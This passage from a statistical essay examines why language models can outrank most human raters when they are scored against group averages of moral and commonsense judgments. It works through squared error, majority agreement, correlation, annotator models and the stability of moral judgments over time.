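|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally typical, deviations independent | 67% | 98% |
| Half typical, half unusual | 49% | 55% |
| Half of σ² is level variance | 38% | 63% |

For the populations in the last two rows, the model beats nearly everyone on a long test only if its MSE is below about half of σ². But these populations can also help a model. On 500 items, a model whose MSE is 10% *higher* than the average person's would beat only 6% of people if everyone were equally typical, but about 27% if half of σ² were level variance, because it would do better than the harshest and most lenient people.

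A person's deviations from the mean can also be systematic. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) analysed about 20,000 people's judgments of faces, artworks, photographs and jokes, and could use 10 to 20 of a person's judgments to predict their ratings of things they had not yet seen. This would be impossible if every deviation were random. With artworks, people differed mainly in how much they preferred figurative to abstract work, and 28% leaned the opposite way from the population. These people will differ from the mean in a consistent way across many paintings. The share was much smaller when a different sample rated the same artworks, and Higashi detected no such reversals for faces. The datasets included no ratings of moral scenarios, which might resemble either artworks or faces in this respect.

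The design of the everyday-norms study builds in some persistence because each participant's 50 scenarios combined 10 behaviours with 5 situations. Someone with unusual views about dogs in public places may have had five chances to express them.

### When the reference is only a sample

So far the target has been μ, but researchers score people and models against a reference mean from n raters. The effect on a person's score depends on whether that mean includes their own rating.

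If it is, the person has pulled the target towards themselves. Their distance from the reference mean is (1 − 1/n) times their own deviation from μ, minus 1/n times the sum of the other raters' deviations. For independent raters, the expected square of this is

σ²(1 − 1/n)

If researchers leave the person out and use the mean of the other n − 1 raters, the person's deviation and the sampling error of that mean add up:

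σ² + σ²/(n − 1) = σ² × n/(n − 1)

A perfect tracker, which answers μ on every item, still has an expected squared error of σ²/n against the mean of all n raters, because that mean has sampling error.

| Raters per item | Person included | Person left out | Perfect tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5σ² | 2σ² | 0.5σ² |
| 5 | 0.8σ² | 1.25σ² | 0.2σ² |
| 40 | 0.975σ² | 1.026σ² | 0.025σ² |

A model's expected squared error against the reference is its mean squared tracking error plus σ²/n. To beat the average person whose rating is included in the reference, the model's mean squared tracking error must be below σ²(1 − 2/n), which is 0.6σ² with five raters per item and 0.95σ² with forty. With two raters the threshold is zero, so even a model that predicted the population mean exactly would only tie with them.

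Leaving the person's own rating out of the average removes this handicap, provided the model is scored against the average of the same n − 1 raters. Both errors then include the same additional σ²/(n − 1), so the condition is again a tracking error below σ². *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* scored its raters this way, although it used correlations. Strimling and colleagues compared participants with averages that included their own ratings. With forty raters, this lowers the average participant's squared error by only 2.5%, and correcting for it would slightly improve the models' ranks.

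Neuroscientists use the same pair of calculations to estimate a *noise ceiling*, the best score a true model could be expected to get given the noise in the data. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) get the upper estimate by comparing each subject with an average that includes the subject, and is therefore overfitted to that person. They get the lower estimate by leaving the subject out of the average. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* adds that a model not significantly below the ceiling cannot be statistically rejected, and that only more data could reveal its remaining faults. For the everyday norms, with σ² near 4.1 and forty raters, the corresponding limit is an MSE of about 0.10. A model at that limit would miss the reference means by roughly 0.32 points, and these data could not distinguish it from one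 that matched every population mean exactly.

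## The same effect in agreement, correlation and inferred labels

Many studies of moral judgment count how often a judge sides with the majority, correlate the judge's ratings with the average ratings, or estimate the right answers statistically from everyone's labels, rather than reporting squared error. Individual variation lowers people's scores on all of these measures, though by different amounts, so a model that follows the group closely can outrank most people on any of them.

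### Siding with the majority

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no items, 80% of people give the same answer to each, and the majority's answer is the answer key. The average person scores 80. If each person has the same 80% chance of matching the majority on every item, independently of the other items, scores have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points. A model that picks the majority's answer on 90 items is 2.5 standard deviations above the average person and scores higher than more than 99% of people, even though it gets one item in ten wrong.

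That rank depends heavily on how much people agree:

| Share of people in the majority on each item | Average person's score | Standard deviation | People beaten by a model that scores 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 4.9 | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80 | 4.0 | 99% |
| 90% | 90 | 3.0 | 42% |
| 95% | 95 | 2.2 | 1% |

The model performs equally well in every row. To beat the average person, it has to pick the minority side less often than the average person does, which is at a rate equal to the minority's share. Contested items therefore help the model most. On an item that splits 51 to 49, the average person matches the majority 51% of the time, while a judge who knows which side is larger scores 100%.

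A small panel makes the answer key less reliable. If 80% of a population would say yes to an item, a majority of three randomly chosen people will still say no about 10% of the time. A judge who always sides with the population's majority would score 90% against such panels. Each of the three panellists would score 84% on average, because their own vote helps decide the key. A fourth randomly chosen person would score 74%.

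### Correlating with the average

A correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together across items. Adding a constant to all of a person's ratings, or stretching them around their average, doesn't change it. In the earlier table of ratings for shouting, eating and laughing, Carl's ratings of 0, 4 and 8 correlate perfectly with the population means of 2, 5 and 8, because they are a harsher and more spread-out version of those means. Ana and Ben both have a correlation of 0.94. But Ben has the lowest squared error of the three, and Carl and Ana tie for the highest.

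A correlation reflects less of a person's individual variance than squared error does. Level doesn't affect it, and neither does any part of pattern that comes from using more or less of the scale. The rest of pattern and all of occasion still lower the correlation. When the score is agreement with a majority, level, pattern and occasion all matter, but only if they switch an answer between yes and no.

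How high should we expect one person's correlation to be? Let V be the variance of the population means across items, and let E be pattern variance plus occasion variance. The *single-rater reliability* is

r = V / (V + E)

which is the share of the variance in one person's ratings that comes from differences between the items themselves. If a person's pattern is unrelated to the population means, the covariance between their ratings and those means is V. Their expected correlation with the population mean is then about

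V / √(V × (V + E)) = √r

Averaging the ratings of k people divides E by k. Substituting E/k into the definition gives the *Spearman–Brown formula*:

reliability of the mean of k people = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The square root of this is the expected correlation between the mean of k people and the population mean.

| Single-rater reliability | One person's correlation | Correlation of the mean of ten people |
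|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The gain from averaging can be large even with a few raters. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five raters scored chatbots' answers to questions about diabetic kidney disease. The reliability of the accuracy scores was 0.647 for a single rater and 0.902 for the five-rater mean, which matches the value from the formula.

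Reliability also depends on which items the researchers choose. If V equals E, r is 0.5. If they use more extreme items, and the population means are twice as spread out, V quadruples and r rises to 0.8. One person's expected correlation with the population means then rises from 0.71 to 0.89, although people disagree about each item as much as before. A test with items ranging from murder to rescuing a child will produce high correlations for nearly everybody.

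### Rereading a correlation of 0.95

The best-known correlation of this kind comes from Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*. They took moral scenarios from five published papers, conditioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 16 of them, and had it rate the other 464, which included yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car. The model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with the average human ratings. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) disputes the view that such models can stand in for people in psychological research, and cites this result as an early example of that view.

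If single-rater reliability on these scenarios was 0.5, the mean of ten people's ratings would have a correlation of 0.95, and a typical participant's ratings would have a correlation of 0.71. But the scenarios ranged from very moral to very immoral, so the reliability was probably higher. The study of disgust discussed earlier also mixed moral and immoral scenarios, and its averages and variances imply a reliability of at least 0.68. At 0.68, one person's expected correlation would be 0.82, and the mean of four or five people's ratings would reach 0.95.

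Either way, the correlation is a strange argument for using the model as a participant, because a judge that correlates with the average at 0.95 has much less individual variation than a typical person. Dillion and colleagues make a similar point. They call their finding "just one anecdote", warn that language models approximate average judgments better than they capture variation, and conclude that any one model can act as only a single participant.

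A high correlation also leaves room for large errors. A later study led by Matthew Grizzard compared ratings of 60 situations from the same version of GPT-3.5 and from GPT-4o with the average ratings of 940 people. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did and bad actions as worse. This resembles how Carl uses the scale, and a correlation does not measure that kind of difference.

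The university's notice also criticises the models for using few distinct ratings. Across the 60 situations, one model gave nine different scores and the other 16, while the human ratings had 57 different values. This criticism seems weaker, because the human figures are averages of many people's ratings, which can fall between the points of the scale. A single participant choosing from a nine-point scale couldn't give more than nine different ratings.

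### Inferring the right answer from the labels

Majority votes and averages give every rater equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate how often each observer errs when nobody knows the true answers. Their problem was medical: several doctors had taken a history from the same patient, and the histories disagreed. Researchers now use the method to combine labels from crowd workers. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips labelled for boredom, engagement and similar states, describes the procedure in four steps:

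1. Use everyone's labels to make a first guess at the correct label for each item.
2. Compare each annotator with those guesses to estimate the annotator's error rates.
3. Work out the most likely labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule is met, such as a fixed number of rounds.

The error rates are specific to each category. An annotator might miss half of the texts that express a moral value but almost never see one where there is none, and the method keeps these two rates separate. The weight given to a label then depends on who gave it and what it was.

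Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, show how this can overturn a majority. Suppose that 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2, and that three annotators label an item 1, 1 and 2. The first two annotators put the label 1 on 40% and 30% of the items that really belong to category 2. The third puts the label 2 on only 10% of the items that belong to category 1. For each category, multiply its share of all items by the probability that each annotator would have given the label they did:

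category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

category 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives category 1 a probability of 11%, despite its two votes out of three.

The method assumes that annotators' errors are independent of one another given an item's true label, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states. This is close to assuming that the covariance C from the earlier formula is zero, and it can fail for similar reasons. Passonneau and Carpenter recall a project in which annotators looking for names in text tended to miss the same difficult ones. Such shared errors look like agreement. In the extreme case, where too many annotators always give the wrong answer, the method "cannot separate the truth from the lies".

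The inferred label is therefore a more careful summary of what the annotators said, not an external standard like T. It can still contain an error they share.

### Language models as extra annotators

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, applied a variant of this method to moral values in text. The task comes from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Annotators mark which of these a text expresses, so they are classifying moral language and not judging whether anybody acted well. The study used three existing collections:

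| Texts | Number of texts | Annotators | Human annotations per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 33,686 | 23 | 3.8 |
| Reddit comments | 17,885 | 6 | 3.4 |
| News passages | 54,867 | 654 | 1.3 |

The main comparison covered Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Skorski and Landowska added each in turn to the human annotators, fitted the statistical model, and ranked all the annotators by *balanced accuracy*, which averages how often an annotator detects a value that is present and how often the annotator correctly reports that a value is absent. They conclude that the models typically rank among the top 25% of annotators.

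The percentile ranks are coarse where there are few annotators. On the Reddit comments, each language model is ranked against six people, so a percentile of 100 means first of seven and a percentile of 14 means last. DeepSeek and Llama both came last at detecting whether a comment had any moral content, although they came first for care and sanctity. The tweets had 23 annotators, so one place is worth about four percentile points. Only the news collection has enough people for a fine-grained ranking, and there the three models placed between the 75th and 98th percentiles on the five values. GPT-5 mini, which the study also lists for that collection, ranked lower, between the 45th and 81st percentiles.

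The news collection has a different weakness. Its passages averaged 1.3 annotations each, so at least two thirds of them had a label from only one person. Once a language model's labels were added, its label was one of only two that determined the inferred answer for each of those passages. People's labels also helped determine the answers they were scored against, but a typical person labelled only about a hundred passages, while the model labelled all of them. It is hard to say how much this raised the models' ranks. Scoring each judge against answers inferred only from the other judges' labels would show the size of the effect.

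### Caution that people share

On average, the models missed 19.4% of the moral values that the method inferred were present, while people missed 52.7%. But the models raised more false alarms, reporting a value in 16.1% of the cases where it was absent, compared with 10.1% for people.

The annotators as a group were reluctant to say that a moral value was present, so this gap does not look like individual variation. If three annotators with these average error rates voted, and their errors were independent, the majority would falsely report a value only 2.9% of the time, compared with 10.1% for one person. But the majority would miss 54% of the values that are present, slightly more than one person does, because the annotators share the tendency to miss them.

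Unlike a majority vote, the inferred labels give more weight to a person flagging a value than to a person not flagging it. With the average error rates, a flag multiplies the odds in the value's favour by (1 − 0.527)/0.101 = 4.7, while the absence of a flag multiplies them by 0.527/0.899 = 0.59. One flag therefore outweighs two people not flagging the value and roughly balances three. A language model that flags freely will match such labels more often than it would match a majority vote, so part of its lead comes from the choice of labels used to score it.

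The comparison also depends on the score, because balanced accuracy gives equal weight to finding values and avoiding false alarms, however rare the values are. At the average rates above, people would make fewer total errors than the models if a value appeared in less than about 15% of texts. Rarity also affected the scores in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, which tested GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo on the Reddit comments. Their accuracy for individual foundations was between 0.90 and 0.98, mainly because most comments didn't contain the foundation and the models correctly marked it as absent.

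Skorski and Landowska think the annotators missed moral content. They selected posts in which the models had detected much more moral content than people had, and an independent expert agreed with the models' labels in most cases. In one example, a comment about whether Macron should "dispose of the Algerian dictator", Claude detected care, fairness and authority, while the annotators detected nothing. The check is some evidence of a shared human bias, but it covered only posts selected in this way and relied on one person's judgment of what counts as moral language.

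### The same comments, scored by majority vote

In *Large Language Models meet moral values*, Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) had already compared people with models on part of the same Reddit collection. They removed one annotator at a time and scored both that annotator and the model against the majority label of the remaining annotators.

The main score was F1, which combines *precision* (the share of a judge's flags that are right) with *recall* (the share of the values present that the judge finds). Averaged over the five values and weighted by the number of labels, GPT-4 scored 0.66 and the annotators 0.59. When compared with the best annotator for each value, GPT-4 scored slightly lower, 0.69 against 0.71. Its recall was higher than the best annotators' (0.84 against 0.71) but its precision was lower (0.63 against 0.73), which is consistent with GPT-4 flagging values more freely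 than people do. On the simpler question of whether a comment had any moral content, GPT-4 had higher accuracy than people (0.94 against 0.88) but a lower F1 (0.81 against 0.84).

Bulla and colleagues found it counter-intuitive that a program could outdo people at recognising human values. Their explanation, which fits the arithmetic, is that the answer key combines several people's judgments and GPT-4 may resemble that combination more closely than one average person does. Skorski and Landowska object that strict majority voting kept only the less ambiguous cases, and that the ranking of annotators wasn't statistically robust. Both objections are reasonable with so few annotators, but the second also applies to Skorski and Landowska's own Reddit rankings.

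### Common sense, where most models lost

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) found that language models do not always outrank most people when the group supplies the answers, so following the group is not easy for them. The study used the responses of 2,046 people, nearly all in the United States, to 4,407 statements such as "A ball is round" and "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Each person saw 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. About 23 people rated each statement.

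The researchers put the same two questions to 35 language models. A judge's score combined how often the judge held the majority view with how often the judge correctly predicted it. Twenty-five of the models scored below the median person. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, outscored 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus outscored only about a third.

One possible reason is that people had an advantage because their own votes counted towards the majority. On a statement that divides the population evenly, one of 23 raters will match the panel's majority 58% of the time, while someone outside the panel will match it half the time. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that the results held when they counted the model's vote too. When the population leans heavily one way, a single vote hardly ever changes the majority.

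A better explanation is that the models didn't follow the majority closely enough. Their average score was 71.9%, and even Mixtral's was only 82.3%. The ranks suggest that a typical person scored around 80%, so most models were further from the majority than most people were.

Each person's test also had only 50 statements. At that length, chance alone spreads people's scores by nearly 6 points, so a lead of about 2 points corresponds to only about the 65th percentile, close to what Mixtral achieved.

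Yes-or-no scoring also heavily penalized small departures from average opinion. Of the 21 people who rated the statement about showing up, 12 agreed and nine disagreed. Claude 3 Opus disagreed and lost the point. On a rating scale, a view so close to the middle of opinion would have lost little. With only 21 raters, most of the population might in fact disagree with the statement.

The models in the everyday-norms study had an easier task in one respect, because their prompt asked them to estimate an average, while the first question here asked for the model's own view. The second question here did ask what most people would think, but that evidently wasn't enough to improve most models' results. They did about equally well on both questions, largely because they nearly always gave the same answer to both.

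The choice of statements probably mattered more. Almost all the models scored better on facts and descriptions of the physical world than on figures of speech and social matters, and the collection contained many aphorisms and claims from campaign emails. Model size also mattered. A tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 8.6 points, and the sample included some very small models. But size can't fully explain the scores, since Flan-T5-XXL, an older and fairly small model, did about as well as a version of GPT-4.

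A separate analysis also points to poor tracking. Nguyen and colleagues gave each statement a score for how widely people agreed about it and how well they predicted that agreement, then calculated the same score from each model's answers. The best models' scores correlated at 0.43 with the human scores. The researchers compare this with 0.60, the correlation between two random halves of the human sample. By the Spearman–Brown formula, this implies a reliability of about 0.75 for the full sample, so a model that reproduced the population's true scores would have an expected correlation of about √0.75 = 0.87 with the sample's scores. The models were therefore further from the highest attainable correlation than the comparison with 0.60 suggests.

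## How large the individual part is, and whether it is error

A survey that asks each person only once can estimate σ², but not how much of it is settled disagreement and how much would change if people were asked again a week later. That split affects how we should interpret a model outscoring people. Few people would defend their passing fluctuations, so a judge without them has a real advantage, but it is less clear that a judge is better for lacking other people's convictions.

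### Separating the parts

Researchers separate the parts by having several people rate the same items at least twice. A *variance component analysis* then estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from items, from raters, from particular combinations of rater and item, and from whatever changes between occasions. The usual model has *crossed random effects*. "Crossed" means many raters judge many of the same items, and "random" means the analysis treats both raters and items as samples from larger populations.

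Repeated ratings are enough because of what two ratings have in common. The figures below are for a hypothetical survey with a ten-point scale. The covariance is the average product of the two ratings' distances from the overall average.

| Pair of ratings | What they share | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different items | Level | 1 |
| Different people, same item | Item | 4 |
| Same person, same item, different days | Item, level and pattern | 6.5 |
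| A rating paired with itself | Everything | 8 |

The level variance is 1 and the item variance is 4. Subtracting both from 6.5 leaves a pattern variance of 1.5, and subtracting 6.5 from 8 leaves an occasion variance of 1.5. The level, pattern and occasion variances add up to a σ² of 4. Software normally estimates all the parts at once from the same information. Without the third row, we would know only that the pattern and occasion variances add up to 3.

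Some researchers summarize the result with a *beholder index*, which Hönekopp proposed in 2006 for ratings of facial attractiveness. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018) describes it as the proportion of stable variance that comes from private taste. In the example, pattern makes up 1.5 of the 5.5 points of variance from items and patterns, so the index is 27%. A second version also counts level as private taste, which gives 2.5 out of 6.5, or 38%. It's unclear which version is right, because someone who rates every face highly may like faces more than other people do or may just prefer high numbers.

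Kramer and colleagues discuss the index because the more common measure, Cronbach's alpha, can make agreement look much stronger than it is. Researchers who apply alpha to raters treat each rater like a test question, so alpha rises as they add raters. With 44 raters whose ratings correlate at only 0.3, alpha is 0.95. Hönekopp found that private and shared taste could contribute equally to judgments even when alpha was that high. Kramer and colleagues had students rate 200 faces twice and found that the two also contributed about equally to judgments of trustworthiness and dominance.

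Like single-rater reliability, the beholder index depends on the choice of items. If the item means in the example were twice as spread out, the first version of the index would fall from 27% to 9%, although σ² would still be 4.

*A variance component analysis of the moral circle* examined which beings people think deserve moral concern, using 836 participants from the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The being judged, the person judging and the combination of the two each explained a substantial amount of the variance. People therefore differed in how much concern they had overall and in which beings they had it for. To find out how much of this variation lasts, researchers need to ask the same people the same moral questions again.

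### The same dilemmas a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, put six dilemmas to 288 people twice, 6 to 8 days apart. In each dilemma, someone could save five people by causing the death of one. Participants rated whether that person should do it, using a seven-point scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not", with "neither" in the middle. The researchers changed the characters' names between rounds to make the dilemmas harder to recognise.

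On average, 49% of ratings changed, by almost two points. In 14% of cases the rating crossed the midpoint, and these reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than half the scale. Only 5% of participants gave the same rating on all six dilemmas both times, though 46% never crossed the midpoint. The instability came more from many people changing a few answers than from a few people changing most of theirs.

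The correlation between the first and second ratings of a dilemma was 0.66 on average. Everyone in this calculation rated the same dilemma, so item variance plays no part in it, and only level and pattern carry over from one week to the next. If ratings vary about as much in both weeks, then

correlation = (level + pattern) / (level + pattern + occasion) = 0.66

About two thirds of the variance between people on a dilemma is stable, and about one third changes from one occasion to the next. For individual dilemmas, the correlation between rounds ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, so the share that changes ranged from 45% down to 26%. A third round, a week after the second, had a correlation of 0.74 with it.

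These shares don't measure how often people changed their answers. In the Transplant dilemma, only 30% of ratings changed, but the correlation was 0.61. In the Baby dilemma, 51% changed and the correlation was 0.74. This can happen if people mostly agree about Transplant, because the variance in ratings is then small, and small fluctuations make up a large share of it.

Thinking again can only partly reduce one person's error, because some of the variance is stable across occasions. Averaging one person's answers over many weeks would leave an expected squared error of at least 0.66σ² against the population mean, while averaging one answer from each of two people leaves 0.5σ².

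It also means people's earlier answers are fairly weak predictors of their later ones. The average squared difference between two of a person's answers to the same dilemma is 0.68σ² (twice the occasion variance), not much less than the average squared difference between a person's answer and the population mean, which is σ². If the correlation were below 0.5, people's answers would typically be closer to the population mean than to their own answers from the week before.

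Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that answers to sacrificial dilemmas are not unusually unstable, even though the dilemmas set moral concerns against each other on purpose. Their result, 0.66, fell within the range of retest correlations for other moral tests and questionnaires, which ran from 0.44 to 0.82. Helzer and colleagues had found the same figure in an earlier study of five dilemmas.

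But these numbers don't all measure the same thing. Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average answer across five dilemmas, and many of the questionnaires also combine several answers into one score. Combining answers cancels some of the occasion variance, so a single answer is usually less stable than the score to which it contributes. Answers to individual questionnaire statements may therefore be less stable than answers to the dilemmas. (Helzer's participants could say only yes or no, which discards information and probably lowered their correlation.)

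### Whether people had reasons to change

In this design, a person who changes their mind after hearing a good argument adds as much to occasion variance as a person who answers carelessly. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used the third round, which 241 people completed to the researchers' standards, to look for signs that people had changed their answers for reasons.

The researchers expected a reasoned change to last. Instead, people who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing it again. Occasion variance would produce this pattern, because an unusual answer in the second round differs from both the first answer and the third, so it counts as two changes.

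They also expected people who like to reflect and reconsider their beliefs to make more changes, but scores on three tests of these tendencies didn't predict whether ratings changed. Scores on two of the tests were weakly related to reversals, but in opposite directions, and one of those two tests was not very reliable.

Finally, when asked directly, nearly half of the participants said they had thought about the dilemmas outside the study or discussed them with someone, and 16% said they had changed their mind as a result. Those who reported a change of mind and changed at least one rating made about 17% of all the changes between the first two rounds. That is close to their share of the participants, so people who reported a change of mind changed their ratings hardly more often than everyone else. People don't always know why they answer as they do, but together the three results make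 it unlikely that reasons explain most of the changes.

Some of the changes may not be changes in moral judgment, though. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong consider the possibility that people's real judgments are steady but the survey measures them badly, perhaps because participants don't take unrealistic dilemmas seriously. They had already excluded participants who failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions, so a less careful survey would presumably have found more instability. A slip in answering and a wavering judgment have the same effect on a person's score against the average, but we would call only the wavering a flaw in the person's moral judgment.

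Someone who calls capital punishment wrong on Monday and acceptable on Tuesday, having learned nothing in between, has made two judgments that cannot both be correct. This differs from ordering pasta one day and pizza the next, which nobody objects to. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare the change in moral judgment to a disagreement between two equally competent people. Since both judgments come from the same person, there is usually no reason to trust one over the other.

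This argument applies best to the 14% of ratings that crossed the midpoint. Someone who moves from 5 to 6 has not contradicted themselves. Someone who is undecided may have no single number to report, and the average of many answers might describe their view better than any one answer, which is another reason to treat occasion variance as something to remove.

### Shared outrage and scattered dollars

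Stable differences between people need not be moral disagreements, because people also differ in how they turn a judgment into a number. The best-known evidence comes from an Exxon-funded study of punitive damages, which a court orders a defendant to pay as punishment, on top of compensation. For *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997), Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of a Texas county. Each participant read ten cases in which a customer had sued a company over an injury. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and another rated how severely the company deserved punishment, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group set punitive damages in dollars.

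The researchers then simulated juries. For each of 28 versions of the cases, they drew 12 responses at random and took the median as the jury's verdict. They repeated this with new draws and calculated how strongly one set of 28 verdicts correlated with another.

| Response | 12-person juries | 30-person juries |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

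Sunstein and colleagues conclude that people's moral judgments of such cases are "remarkably widely shared". Average punishment ratings from men and women, from rich and poor, and from different ethnic and age groups put the cases in almost the same order, with a median correlation of 0.99. Women were slightly harsher than men.

But all of these correlations compare medians or averages, and according to a footnote, individuals within each group still varied considerably. The Spearman–Brown formula can be used to estimate roughly how much. If the mean of 12 people's punishment ratings has a reliability of 0.89, a single person's rating has a reliability of about 0.40. For outrage, the single-rating reliability is 0.36. (The formula applies to means, but the researchers found that using means instead of medians made little difference on these two scales.) Every simulated jury had new members,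 so differences in people's overall rating level count as disagreement here, and these reliabilities are the item variance divided by the sum of the item variance and σ². This puts σ² at about 1.5 times the variance between cases for punishment and 1.8 times for outrage. A population can therefore share its outrage, in that the median of one group of twelve closely resembles that of another, even though most of the variance in single ratings is individual.

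The dollar awards were far less predictable. In one case, the median jury awarded $2 million, but the 95% range ran from $500,000 to $15 million. The study's explanation is that a rating scale has a labeled top and bottom, whereas dollars have no upper limit and nothing to indicate how much money expresses a given amount of anger. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998), the technical version of the study, notes that such scatter is typical of judgments on unbounded scales.

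Particularly good support for this explanation comes from comparing jury verdicts with the community's view of the right amount, defined as the median of everybody's awards for a case. Verdicts from 12-person dollar juries correlated with these medians at 0.69, while verdicts from punishment juries, whose members had never named an amount, correlated at 0.77. Asking for dollars apparently added so much scatter that punishment verdicts predicted the community's dollar amounts better than dollar verdicts did.

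The problem is probably milder on a scale from 0 to 6, but one person's 4 may still express the same anger as another person's 5. Sunstein and colleagues found more agreement on the ranking of cases than on the numbers. Asking people again would not expose this difference, since someone who favours high numbers will probably favour them next week too. The stable two thirds in the dilemma study may therefore include some differences in how people use the scale as well as differences in conviction.

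### An average that nobody holds

Some disagreements are too large to be explained by people using a rating scale differently. Over and Greenberg's *A Data-Driven Approach To Understanding Your Morality* reports a survey in which 359 Americans each rated about 130 of 323 scenarios from 0 (not at all immoral) to 5 (extremely immoral). Ratings for most scenarios covered the full range. One of the most polarizing scenarios involved a person who cooks and eats their own dog after a car has killed it.

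In a simplified version of this result, half of the ratings are 0 and half are 5, so the mean is 2.5 even though nobody gave a rating near it. These ratings could come from two camps of people who never change their minds, or from a population in which everyone is undecided and equally likely to answer 0 or 5 on any given day.

| | Two camps | Everyone undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Population mean | 2.5 | 2.5 |
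| Individual variance σ² | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Correlation between two weeks | 1 | 0 |
| One person's average over many weeks | 0 or 5 | 2.5 |

The two populations would look the same in a single survey. In both, a model that answers 2.5 matches the mean exactly and outscores every person. Rewarding that answer seems reasonable in the undecided population, because each person's own answers also average 2.5. In the divided population, however, an answer of 2.5 means that eating the dog is moderately wrong, which both camps would reject.

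Suppose there is an external standard, and the correct answer is 0. One camp is exactly right, and the other is off by 5. People's squared errors average 12.5, while the mean's squared error is 6.25, so the mean does better than people do on average, even though half of the population does better than the mean. If the correct answer is 5, the other camp is exactly right and both error figures are the same. The mean is right only if eating one's dog is moderately wrong, and the existence of two camps is no evidence that it is.

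Over and Greenberg fitted a separate statistical model to each participant in their survey, predicting that person's ratings from how relevant various moral principles were to each scenario. About eight principles were enough for most people, but different people needed different ones. Principles such as loyalty and Christianity mattered more to conservatives, while prejudice and unfairness mattered more to progressives. On scenarios not used for fitting, the median personal model explained 47% of the variance in ratings. This figure is hard to interpret because some of it comes from predicting that a person will condemn what everybody condemns. The link with politics is better evidence that people's disagreements reflect lasting differences in values.

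### A shared norm or a personal view

Whether a lasting disagreement counts as an error depends partly on what the rater is supposed to report. On one view, the rater is estimating a common norm. Strimling and colleagues treat judgments of appropriateness this way, which is natural for many everyday questions. Someone who thinks guests at a formal dinner may start eating before the host, when nearly everyone else thinks they should wait, is mistaken about the custom. If norms are whatever most people accept, the population mean is close to being the right answer by definition, and all of σ² is error, including the stable part.

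The other view is that people use ratings to state what they believe is right. A vegetarian who rates eating beef as seriously wrong may know how unusual her rating is. Telling her that she is three points from the average gives her no new information about beef, and she would not accept it as a correction. On this view, the stable part of her deviation is a conviction, and only the part that changes from one occasion to the next is clearly an error. Kramer and colleagues make a similar argument about faces, objecting to dismissing people's private standards as noise.

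Both views can be partly true of the same ratings, and changing the question shows how much each contributes. Pegado, Hendriks and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Representations Behind ‘Social Norm’ Inferences In Humans*, had people judge whether vocal reactions, such as a gasp of admiration or a groan of disgust, were appropriate to various pictures. One group gave their own view and another judged as "most people" would. The correlation between different people was 0.33 in the first group and 0.50 in the second. People were about equally consistent with themselves in both groups, at 0.65 and 0.67.

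If people's own views were already estimates of the common norm, the instruction should have made no difference. We can estimate how much difference it made by treating the correlations as shares of variance. The correlation between people is the shared part, a person's correlation with themselves minus the correlation between people is the pattern part, and the rest is the occasion part.

| Instruction | Shared | Pattern | Occasion |
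|---|---|---|---|
| Give your own view | 33% | 32% | 35% |
| Judge as most people would | 50% | 17% | 33% |

On this reading, roughly half of the pattern variance disappeared when people set their own views aside, while the occasion share hardly changed. The remaining pattern variance would be lasting disagreement about what most people think, which is error in the ordinary sense because what most people think is a matter of fact. The percentages are rough because Pegado and colleagues correlated matrices of how similar a person's responses were to one another, not the raw ratings. The pictures and noises also involved no moral question.

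The distinction carries over to moral questions, at least to some extent. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a 2026 study of behaviour in simulated traffic, collected separate ratings of personal and social moral judgment. The researchers tested whether the two could be combined and then kept them separate.

A lifelong conviction can still be a prejudice, and if moral questions have right answers, two opposed camps cannot both be right. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention that many philosophers think we should trust our judgments less when equally competent people disagree with us. That is a reason for both camps to be less confident about the dog, but not a reason to settle on 2.5. The population mean can show that a stable disagreement is an error only if the question was about the population.

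### Models on questions that divide people

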